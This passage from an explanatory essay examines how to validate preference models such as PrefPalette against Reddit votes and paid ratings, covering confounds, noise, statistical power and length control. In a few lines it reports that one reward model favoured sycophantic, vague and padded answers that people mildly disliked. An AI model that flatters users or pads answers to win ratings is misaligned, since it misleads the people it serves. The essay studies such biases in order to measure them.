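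Moderation also complicates comparisons between forums. Kumar and colleagues point out that r/History gets similar questions to r/AskHistorians but doesn't require detailed academic answers with cited sources. If long answers do better on one forum than the other, the difference could come from readers' tastes or from which answers the moderators allow them to see.

Deleting comments sharply reduces the number of possible comparisons. A thread with n comments has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so deleting 18 of 20 comments reduces the pairs from 190 to one. SHP contains 3,541 pairs from r/AskHistorians and 21,676 from r/explainlikeimfive. Heavy moderation probably accounts for some of this gap, though the forums also differ in traffic.

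The comments that remain after moderation are likely to be more alike in length and sourcing than all the comments people posted, which tends to weaken any correlation between those attributes and votes. A weak correlation between length and votes on r/AskHistorians could mean that readers care little about length, or that moderators had already removed most of the short answers. The claim that "r/AskHistorians values verbosity" may also describe the moderators better than the voters.

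### Asking people directly: PRISM

The main alternative to counting votes is to recruit people and ask them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how important they considered qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

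This design avoids several of the problems with votes. Participants see all the answers to their question together, they don't see each other's ratings, and no moderator has removed any answers beforehand. Each rating is also linked to a participant's profile, so researchers can study individuals as well as totals.

PRISM would still be a poor check on the claim about verbosity. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings, so nobody had to choose between a 60-word answer and a 900-word one. The participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately White, Western and educated, and Kirk and colleagues did not recruit them from any particular forum. One person's 70 on the rating slider may mean the same as another person's 85, so it's safer to compare two ratings by the same person than ratings by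 different people.

Kirk and colleagues compared what people said they valued in the survey with how they explained their choices. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. These two sets of ratings agreed closely for most qualities, but both correlated only weakly with the earlier survey answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. A preference model's weights could therefore match what people say they want in general but not what they say about a particular choice.

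### When the answers are too alike

Votes and ratings can record a preference about an attribute only if that attribute differs between the answers people compare. For example, a grieving person might want a reply that draws on their religious faith, but if they are choosing between four secular replies, their choice has to depend on something else.

To investigate how often this problem arises, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday chatbot requests. For most requests, the researchers had selected three of the answers to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational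 values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

People's choices varied widely on both dimensions within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores.

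Developers usually sample candidate answers independently, from one model or several, with some randomness in word choice. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from one model, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival answer. More randomness didn't reliably help, because a model can word the same values in many different ways.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely if the set already contains one of the same kind. In practice, they prompted a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

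To test whether negatively correlated sampling improves what a model can learn, researchers generated new answers to PRISM's opening messages, had GPT-4o pick the answers that best matched a given value, and fine-tuned models on those choices. With ordinary sampling, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With negatively correlated sampling, the figure was about 70–90%. Because GPT-4o made the choices, these results are evidence about the candidate answers, not about what any group of people prefers.

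Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons.

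This method is limited as a way to check attribute weights, because a prompt that asks for diverse values may produce four answers that are similar in length and equally free of sarcasm. To measure preferences about verbosity, researchers would need to ask for answers that differ in verbosity.

### Votes or ratings?

| | Reddit votes | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Registered users who read the thread and decide to vote | 1,500 paid English speakers | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
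| What they see | Comments that moderators left up, with the most popular ones near the top | Up to four answers to the same message | Four answers to the same message |
| Whose question it is | Usually somebody else's | Their own | Sometimes their own, sometimes the researchers' |
| What can sway them | Other people's votes | Knowing that researchers will read their ratings | Knowing that researchers will read their choices |
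| What the data record | One total per comment | Each person's ratings | Each person's choices |

Li and colleagues argue for votes over ratings, which they say suffer from social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Their example is an annotator who picks a recommendation for the documentary series *Planet Earth* over one for the reality show *Love Island* because it seems more respectable. The bias is well known in psychology, but Li and colleagues don't measure its size in preference datasets.

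The usual reply is that votes measure popularity. Li and colleagues concede in their ethics statement that upvotes may indicate "localized popularity" more than desirability. Voters might also have their own form of social desirability bias. A reader of r/AskHistorians could upvote a long, heavily sourced answer without finishing it, because the forum exists to provide such answers. Such votes would overstate how much people enjoy reading long answers.

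Votes are still the better evidence of what r/AskHistorians rewards, because they at least come from people who read the forum. They are weaker evidence of what those readers would choose on their own. A researcher could get better evidence of this by asking readers to compare answers with the scores hidden, including answers that the moderators had removed.

### Confident answers and missed errors

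Ratings can be misleading even when raters try hard to be accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Online workers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The workers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive.

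A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so assertiveness accounted for about 46% of the variance. Hosking and colleagues note that causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. But the missed errors suggest one way tone could raise a rating without improving the answer. If a preference model trained on such ratings gave assertiveness a large weight, that weight would match the data even if the raters had wanted only correct answers.

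Kirk and colleagues later found related effects in PRISM. Participants gave higher scores to longer answers and answers with numbered lists, and lower scores to refusals and disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Together, the style and refusal features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. They didn't directly test Hosking and colleagues' finding, because they didn't measure assertiveness or ask participants to look for errors. That finding also comes from 2023 models, and raters may miss a different share of errors in the work of today's much more capable models.

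## The correlational check and the r/AskHistorians test

If r/AskHistorians values verbosity, longer answers there should tend to get more votes. Researchers can check this with nothing more than the model's published weights and some real comments:

1. Choose some attributes that the model weights heavily in a community and some that it weights lightly.
2. Measure those attributes in real comments from the community, without using the model.
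3. Calculate the correlation between each attribute and the community's recorded preferences.
4. See whether the heavily weighted attributes have the higher correlations.

Comparing comments from the same thread makes sense because vote totals depend heavily on how many people read the thread. For the two answers about town walls, a researcher would record the difference in length (840 words) and the difference in votes, then do the same for many other pairs. A positive correlation would mean that the longer answer in a pair tends to get more votes.

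### PrefPalette's human validation

Li and colleagues ran this check on PrefPalette, mostly in r/AskHistorians. They chose the two attributes with the highest attention weights there, verbosity and stimulation, and the two with the lowest, security and power. For stimulation, security and power, four trained annotators compared the comments in 100 pairs per attribute on a five-point scale, and the researchers used the majority rating in the correlation. For verbosity, the researchers instead counted characters, both in r/AskHistorians and in r/HighQualityGifs, a forum for animated images where verbosity has a low weight.

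| Attribute | Community | Attention weight | Measured by | Correlation with preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | High | Character count | 0.12 | Unknown sample size |
| Stimulation | r/AskHistorians | High | Annotators | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |
| Security | r/AskHistorians | Low | Annotators | −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.16 |
| Power | r/AskHistorians | Low | Annotators | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |
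| Verbosity | r/HighQualityGifs | Low | Character count | −0.06 | Unknown sample size |

Li and colleagues don't report intervals, so the ones here are calculated from the correlations and the sample size. They also don't state how many pairs they used for verbosity, how often the annotators agreed, or what they did when four people choosing among five options produced no majority. They don't specify the type of correlation either, which matters for Reddit votes because a few comments with thousands of votes can dominate an ordinary correlation but not a rank correlation.

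All five results are in the predicted order, and Li and colleagues conclude that the attention weights "accurately reflect attribute-preference relationships". The annotators rated the comments, but Li and colleagues don't report comparing these ratings with the attribute predictors' scores for the same comments. Their conclusion about the weights is therefore compatible with their admission, mentioned earlier, that they didn't validate the learned attributes directly with human annotations. The comparison would have needed no new annotation, and it would have given some evidence of whether the model's "stimulation" is what people would call stimulating.

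The paper's main text cites the two verbosity correlations as "human validation", but these are the two that involved no annotators. People contributed only by voting, and PrefPalette was also trained on Reddit votes. Li and colleagues don't state whether the pairs in the check were separate from the training data.

The choice of r/HighQualityGifs is also puzzling. PrefPalette gives verbosity its lowest weight in r/NoStupidQuestions, which would have been a closer comparison to r/AskHistorians because people ask and answer questions in both. Comments on a GIF are mostly reactions to the image, so length may play a different role.

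### What 100 pairs can show

The usual way to get an interval for a correlation is to convert r to a quantity z, whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of pairs, n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For stimulation, r is 0.10, so z is also about 0.10, and with 100 pairs the standard error is 0.102. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.29. The data are therefore about equally consistent with the forum's readers slightly disliking stimulating comments and with them moderately liking them.

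The check depends on the gap between the correlations for heavily and lightly weighted attributes, which is harder to measure than either correlation. The correlations of stimulation and power with votes differ by 0.16, and the standard error of the difference is 0.144 if the annotators rated separate pairs for each attribute. The p-value is then about 0.26. If the two attributes had the same true correlation with votes, a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such studies. If the annotators rated the same 100 pairs for both attributes, and the two sets of ratings were correlated at 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.11.

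A study's statistical power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 783 pairs:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1003)² + 3 ≈ 783

With 100 pairs, the chance is only about 17%. Detecting a gap like the one between stimulation and power would take about 610 pairs per attribute.

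Studies this small are common in research on language models and their predecessors. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluation designs used too few items or raters to detect small effects. A sample of 100 can be enough to detect a large effect, but the expected effects here were small.

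Taken together, the five correlations are weak evidence in PrefPalette's favour. They average 0.11 in the two heavily weighted cases and −0.05 in the three lightly weighted ones. If each correlation came from 100 separate pairs, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.08. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the model predicted, would give 0.04.

The ordering alone is even weaker evidence. There are ten ways to choose which two of five results rank highest, so a random ordering would put the two "high" results above the three "low" ones one time in ten.

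The verbosity results could be much more precise than the others, because a computer can count characters in any number of comments. With 100 pairs, the interval for verbosity in r/AskHistorians would run from −0.08 to 0.31. With 10,000 pairs, the number Li and colleagues extracted from each subreddit, it would run from 0.10 to 0.14, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between r/AskHistorians and r/HighQualityGifs. But the correlation in r/HighQualityGifs would then be reliably negative, between −0.08 and −0.04. Readers there would slightly prefer short comments rather than being indifferent to length.

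PrefPalette gives each of 19 attributes a weight in each of 45 communities, for a total of 855 weights. The check covers five of them. Testing the extremes is sensible when annotation is expensive, since the model's predictions differ most there. However, anyone who has read the rules of r/AskHistorians could have guessed that long answers do well there. It would be more informative to test surprising weights, such as the high weight on tradition in r/2meirl4meirl.

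### How much a correlation of 0.12 amounts to

A correlation of 0.12 means that length accounts for 1.4% of the variance in preferences. It's also possible to convert it into a rate of correct guesses. If differences in length and votes follow a joint normal distribution, the probability that the longer comment wins is:

½ + arcsin(0.12) / π ≈ 0.54

Always picking the longer comment would therefore be right about 54% of the time. This figure is approximate because real votes aren't normally distributed. With the coding used earlier for WebGPT, it would be 56%.

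PrefPalette picks the winner in r/AskHistorians 91.6% of the time. Under the same normal model, that accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.97 between its predictions and the votes. Length alone can't account for much of that accuracy, even though verbosity has the top weight. The attributes as a group don't account for much of it either, since a version of PrefPalette with posting times but no attributes reaches 90.5%.

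Li and colleagues say the correlations are small because many factors shape a preference, which is reasonable. If the 19 attributes were unrelated to each other, equally important, and together explained every vote, each would have a correlation of only √(1/19), or about 0.23, with preference. Votes also depend on timing, visibility and luck, so 0.12 for a leading attribute isn't suspiciously low.

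But correlations would also be small if the weights were wrong. Under this defence, a correct weight might go with a correlation of 0.12, but that is no reason to think this weight is correct. The defence also makes the sample size harder to justify, because researchers who expect correlations of around 0.1 should plan for about 800 pairs instead of 100.

Noisy ratings could also be part of the explanation. When annotators disagree at random, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of their variance that isn't noise. If the reliability were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as 0.10. Reporting how often the annotators agreed would have let readers correct for this.

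### Comparing an unsigned weight with a signed correlation

An attention weight has no sign, so it can't predict whether a correlation will be positive or negative. If readers in r/AskHistorians disliked sarcasm, it could have a high weight and a correlation of −0.3 with votes. The weight would correctly reflect that sarcasm matters there, but the check would count this as a failure because it tests whether high weights go with positive correlations.

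It follows that the phrase "values verbosity" gets its direction from the correlation of 0.12 and not from the weight.

The simplest fix is to ignore the signs of the correlations. The heavily weighted cases still have the highest values, at 0.12 and 0.10, against 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04 for the others. However, the gap between stimulation and power shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04. Ignoring signs also makes noise look like signal. With 100 pairs, an attribute unrelated to votes would have an absolute correlation of 0.08 on average, barely below stimulation's 0.10.

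A better fix is to use a signed measure for the model too. A researcher could use PrefPalette's scoring formula to calculate how much verbosity raises or lowers each comment's score, then compare that with the votes. Alternatively, the researcher could ignore the model's internals and correlate each attribute with both the model's choices and people's choices.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, took the second approach with five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used pairs in which a language model had rewritten one answer to have more of a feature, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people mildly disliked the features and the reward model favoured them.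 If the weights had been unsigned, the reward model could have seemed merely to exaggerate a human preference.

Their sample was the same size as PrefPalette's, but they were looking for a gap three times as large. For a single feature with correlations of −0.12 and 0.36, 100 pairs would give a p-value below 0.001 if the two correlations were independent.

### Does character count measure verbosity?

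Verbosity usually means using more words than necessary. PrefPalette trained its verbosity predictor on rewrites meant to preserve a comment's meaning, so the predictor may measure padding more than length. Character count rises with padding, but also with every extra fact and source. The correlation of 0.12 could therefore describe a different attribute from the one with the high weight.

People or language models could have judged verbosity directly. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes. When two models each gave a consistent verdict on which answer was more verbose, they agreed 96.5% of the time, one of the highest rates for any attribute. Another option would have been to run PrefPalette's own verbosity predictor on the comments and report how both its scores and character count correlated with votes. If the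 correlation were near zero for the predictor's scores but 0.12 for character count, readers would know that the forum rewards longer answers but not wordier ones.

The choice of measure can decide the result of this kind of check. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who call an attribute important also give higher ratings to AI models that are strong on it. When attributes were measured by proxies calculated from the text, people's stated priorities did not predict their ratings (coefficient 0.00, standard error 0.09). When attributes were measured by how other participants perceived each model, they did (coefficient 0.85, standard error 0.23). The study concerns individuals' stated priorities rather than a community's votes, but its results show the risk of treating a convenient proxy as the attribute itself. For the same reason, a low correlation with character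 count wouldn't refute PrefPalette.

### Testing every weight

The check uses only five correlations, so most of the model remains unexamined. A more thorough check would measure all 19 attributes in all 45 communities. For each community, researchers would rank the attributes by attention weight, rank them again by the size of their correlation with votes, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two. This measure suits attention weights because they have no unit and it uses only their order.

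With 19 attributes, a rank correlation in a single community has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. Averaging over 45 communities would let researchers detect a much weaker correlation.

The researchers should also compare deliberately mismatched data, such as the weights for r/AskHistorians and the correlations from r/RoastMe. If mismatched communities agree just as well as matched ones, the weights mostly reflect what Reddit users like in general. This could well be true of stimulation, which Li and colleagues note is a top attribute across many communities. Its high weight in r/AskHistorians could be correct without distinguishing people who read history answers from other Reddit users. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* includes a control of this kind. Matching people's priorities with the right attributes gave a coefficient of 0.93, while matching them with the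 wrong ones gave −0.06 on average.

Small samples would still be a problem. Suppose the true correlations of the 19 attributes with votes have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 pairs per attribute, sampling error also has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so about half the variance in the measured correlations is noise. Even a perfect set of weights would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measurements, so a mediocre result could be due to bad weights or too few pairs.

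Using 783 pairs for each of the 855 weights would take about 670,000 ratings, which is far too many for four annotators. Language models could do most of the rating, with people checking a sample. Cao and colleagues ran 182.7 million attribute comparisons this way, so 670,000 is feasible. But a language model might rate "tradition" or "power" differently than the forum's users would.

### Fitting the same regression to people and to the model

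Even a complete set of correlations treats each attribute separately, whereas a regression can hold the other measured attributes fixed. Researchers can fit two logistic regressions to the same pairs and attribute measurements, one to predict people's choices and the other to predict the model's, so that both sets of coefficients have signs.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), a different team from PrefPalette's, provide an early example in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on properties such as clarity, friendliness and factual errors, while a program counted words. For each of 29 properties, the researchers recorded +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 for a tie. They treated the lengths as different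 only if the shorter answer had fewer than 70% of the words in the longer one.

They then fitted the same regression to the human votes and to the choices of 32 language models, separately for each type of request. They passed each coefficient through the sigmoid to get the probability that an answer wins if it is better on that property and equal on all the others. On average across request types, an answer that was better at avoiding severe errors but otherwise equal had a 63% chance of winning with human voters and a 76% chance with GPT-4-Turbo.

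Length is a good example of what the method can detect. For requests about facts and explanations, which are the closest to questions on r/AskHistorians, length was among the three properties that human voters liked most. GPT-4-Turbo's top three were the absence of severe errors, clarity and the absence of moderate errors. The regression controlled for the amount of information, as rated by GPT-4-Turbo, so the human preference for length isn't simply a preference for more information. It could still reflect some quality that wasn't on the list.

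Li, Zhou and colleagues measured how similar two judges were by calculating the ordinary correlation between their 29 coefficients for each type of request, then averaging. This is a better basis for comparison than the size of the coefficients, because a correlation isn't affected if one set is uniformly smaller. The human votes came from many people with different tastes, and inconsistent choices pull all the coefficients in a logistic regression towards zero. The regressions predicted 78% of the human choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Some of the difference between 63% and 76% for severe errors may therefore be due to noise in the human votes rather than to people caring less about errors.

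The method assumes that the effects of the properties add up, so it would miss a case where readers like length in a sourced answer but dislike it in an unsourced one. It also relies on GPT-4-Turbo's ratings for both regressions, although four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 93% of the ratings on basic properties.

Cao and colleagues have since extended this approach to 50,013 pairs and measured how well the weights could possibly agree, which PrefPalette's check does not do. They split the data for each language-model judge in half, fitted the weights on each half, and compared the results. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the reliability of the weights was between 0.91 and 0.99. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.58, even when the regressions used the same attribute ratings for every judge. Because each judge's weights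 were stable, sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

They also simulated judges who all shared one set of true weights, to see how high the correlations would be if there were no real differences. For PrefPalette, a similar simulation would show what result to expect from the check if the attention weights were exactly right.

In the same study, Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the recorded preferences in 17 datasets, including 4,000 pairs from the Stanford collection of Reddit votes. Replacing a judge's own weights with the fitted ones raised average agreement with the recorded preferences from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used in the fitting. This is evidence that such weights capture real patterns in the data, because weights fitted only to noise would not improve predictions on new pairs.

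To apply the method to PrefPalette, researchers could measure the 19 attributes in pairs from r/AskHistorians and fit one regression to the votes and another to the model's predictions. The coefficients would probably be similar, because the predictions match the votes in 91.6% of pairs. But neither regression uses the attention weights, so similar coefficients would be evidence only about the model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues likewise say that their own weights describe how a judge behaves, not what it computes internally.

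Testing the attention weights would also require comparing them with the coefficients from the regression on the model's own predictions. If verbosity has the largest attention weight in r/AskHistorians but a coefficient near zero in that regression, the weight is a poor measure of how much verbosity affects the model's predictions, even if longer answers do get more votes.

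## Why an attribute can correlate with preference without being valued

In the check on PrefPalette, length and votes had a correlation of 0.12 in r/AskHistorians. A correlation of this size could appear even if readers there didn't care about length, or mildly disliked it. Readers can also care a great deal about an attribute that barely correlates with their votes. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that PrefPalette could rely too heavily on "spurious attribute correlations" in its training data.

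### Length and detail

Suppose readers vote for detail and ignore length. If detail correlates at 0.20 with votes and 0.6 with length, then length correlates at 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 with votes. The reported correlation is also 0.12, so it is compatible with a forum where padding an answer wins no extra votes.

Detail is a common cause in this example, since it makes answers longer and also wins votes. A researcher who has measured detail can remove its contribution by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how length relates to votes among answers with the same amount of detail. Writing L for length, D for detail and V for votes:

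partial r = (r_LV − r_LD × r_DV) / √((1 − r_LD²) × (1 − r_DV²))

With the numbers above, the top line is 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0, so nothing remains of the correlation with length.

A common cause can push the correlation up or down. Suppose an extra standard deviation of detail raises votes by 0.30 standard deviations, while one of length lowers them by 0.06. The correlation between length and votes is then 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.12 again, although readers dislike length. If the effects were 0.20 and −0.12, the correlation would be zero. Other factors that affect both length and votes, such as posting time or the writer's expertise, can distort the correlation in the same way.

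### Noisy measurements

Noise in the votes shrinks a correlation towards zero, just as noise in the annotators' ratings does. With noise in both, the expected result is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the attribute × reliability of the preference)

A true correlation of 0.20 appears as 0.10 when both reliabilities are 0.5. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can correct for this, but the correction also widens the confidence interval. PrefPalette's result for stimulation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.29. With those reliabilities, the correction would double the result to 0.20, with an interval from about −0.20 to 0.58.

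Noise also makes comparisons between attributes unfair, because ranking them by their correlations favours whichever are easiest to measure. A computer can count characters perfectly, while ratings of stimulation vary from person to person. Even if length and stimulation had the same true correlation with votes, length would appear to matter more.

Noise in the control variable can exaggerate a correlation. In the example with detail, controlling for a perfect measure of detail reduced length's partial correlation to zero. With a measure whose reliability is 0.5, the partial correlation would be about 0.07, which could look like evidence that readers like length for its own sake.

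This worry is realistic because detail is hard to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which analysed the PRISM ratings, used the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words as a proxy for how informative an answer was. This proxy had an association of only 0.01 with how factual and informative participants thought their chosen answer was, compared with 0.09 for length. Of the 12 features in the study, length also had the strongest association with ratings. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after controlling for the other features. Since the proxy captured so little of what participants perceived, those 5.56 points may include much of the value they placed on information.

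### How much the lengths vary

The same taste produces different correlations in different collections of text. Suppose each extra word is worth 0.001 points to readers, and everything else that affects their judgement acts as noise with a standard deviation of 1. If s is the standard deviation of length in words, the correlation is:

r = 0.001s / √((0.001s)² + 1)

The correlation r is about 0.05 on a forum where lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, and about 0.37 on one where the standard deviation is 400 words. Length accounts for 0.25% of the variance on the first forum and 14% on the second, although readers on both value each additional word equally.

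A narrow spread of lengths pushes the correlation towards zero and a wide one pushes it away from zero, but neither can change its sign. If comments in r/HighQualityGifs are all short, this could explain a correlation near zero there, but not a truly negative one. Moderation can also narrow the spread by removing most of the short answers. A regression coefficient per hundred words avoids the problem in this example, because it would be 0.1 on both forums.

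Even a regression can't show what readers would think of lengths they never saw. PRISM's designers asked for answers of 50 words or fewer, and the median answer in the later analysis was 57 words long. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Because the answers were so short, these requests are weak evidence about whether anyone would want 900 words.

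### Verbosity against directness

Li and colleagues report that verbosity has more influence in r/AskHistorians than in any other community they studied, and that directness has less. They attribute this to the forum's standards for thorough answers. But wordy answers tend to be less direct, and when two attributes nearly always change together, it is hard to tell from votes which one matters.

Regression is supposed to separate them, but its weights become unstable. For example, suppose verbosity and directness have a correlation of −0.9 with each other, and verbosity has a correlation of 0.12 with votes. The weights, in standard deviations of votes per standard deviation of the attribute, then depend heavily on the exact correlation between directness and votes:

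| Correlation of directness with votes | Weight on verbosity | Weight on directness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.17 |

A change of 0.04 in one correlation can turn a preference for verbosity into a slight dislike. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each weight would be about 0.23, compared with 0.10 if the two attributes were uncorrelated. The errors have no consistent direction, so retraining a model or drawing a new sample could raise both weights or lower both, as in the table, while barely changing the predictions.

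Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how reward models behave in this situation. They took pairs of answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and picked the preferred answer in each pair with a rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They then trained reward models on the text and preference labels, without the ratings, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data.

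| Correlation between the two qualities in training | Accuracy on new data with the same correlation | Accuracy on data with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss most of the damage. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. PrefPalette's 91.6% accuracy in r/AskHistorians is similarly weak evidence that it has separated verbosity from directness, because it predicts votes on answers in which the two presumably occur together.

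### Questions that call for different lengths

People may want a one-sentence answer about when a town demolished its walls but an essay about why. If length correlates with votes at 0.30 on "why" questions and −0.06 on "when" questions, and the two kinds contribute equally many pairs with the same spread, the pooled correlation is 0.12, which describes neither kind. If the correlations were 0.30 and −0.30, the pooled figure would be zero, even though length would matter for both kinds of question. Disagreement among a community's members can hide a preference in the same way.

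Pooling answers from different threads can also create a correlation. Suppose the answers in an obscure thread average 100 words and 10 votes, while those in a popular thread average 500 words and 100 votes. Within each thread, length has no relationship with votes, and the standard deviations are 100 words and 30 votes. Combining equal numbers of answers from the two threads gives a correlation of 0.74 between length and votes. Pairing answers from the same thread removes this effect, but it doesn't help when the best length differs from thread to thread.

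In a similar example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. In their formula, an answer loses value as its length moves away from the ideal in either direction, so even one type of request has no single "weight on length". If the ideal were 500 words and lengths were evenly distributed on both sides of it, the correlation between length and votes would be zero.

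*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that the weight on length in PRISM varied with the question. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length, and by 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. These changes are sizeable compared with the overall weight of 5.56, so a community's average weight on length depends partly on what its members ask.

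### When to control for length

Researchers often address these problems by controlling for length. This makes sense if length is a nuisance, such as padding that impresses a careless judge. But it can also remove part of what people value, because more detailed answers need more words. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), which studies language models that answer from supplied documents, reports 20 to 24 separate facts per 100 words for every model in one comparison.

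Suppose answers typically contain 22 facts per 100 words, and readers value each fact at 0.01 points and length at nothing. The 900-word answer about town walls then has about 185 more facts than the 60-word one. Those facts are worth 1.85 points, so the longer answer should win 86% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. To a researcher who hasn't counted facts, each extra 100 words will appear to add 0.22 points. Subtracting this "length effect" removes all 1.85 points and makes the two answers look equally good, even though readers preferred the longer one entirely for its facts.

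If the researcher had counted the facts and included both length and fact count in the regression, it would have attributed the preference to the facts, provided that some answers contained more facts than others of the same length. Longer answers don't always contain more of what matters, either. In one family of models in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, the model with the longest answers covered no more of the reference facts than a much smaller model.

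In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that a user preferred short answers. Its median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. When they compared answers of equal length, the loss was about 10 percentage points instead of 18. Across five models, most of the loss came from the answers being shorter, so a comparison at equal length would understate the harm.

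Controlling for too much can also hide a real effect. Participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Those answers may have contained more information, in which case controlling for it removes a confound. But if participants took length itself as a sign of quality, length would have raised their ratings partly by making answers seem more informative, and controlling for perceived informativeness would hide that effect. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

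Participants' comments on the answers don't settle whether they valued length itself. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, which suggests that the weight partly reflects a taste for length. However, the researchers counted requests for "longer" and "more detailed" answers together, so these people may have cared less than others about detail rather than length.

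### Length control in public rankings

The best-known uses of length control are in rankings of chatbots. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of a baseline model. The test tended to favour chatbots that wrote more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. It fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and then predicts the choices with that difference set to zero. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

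The improvement is good evidence that the automatic judge had favored longer answers more than people do, though people may still favor them to some extent. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied a similar method to the human votes. They added the difference in length, divided by the combined length of both answers, to the Bradley–Terry regression, along with counts of headings, bold text and lists. Dividing by the combined length makes a gap of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

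Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena warns that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For example, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena later extended the method to emotional tone in *Sentiment Control*, which has the same limitation because positive answers may also be better.

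### Desirability and information mass

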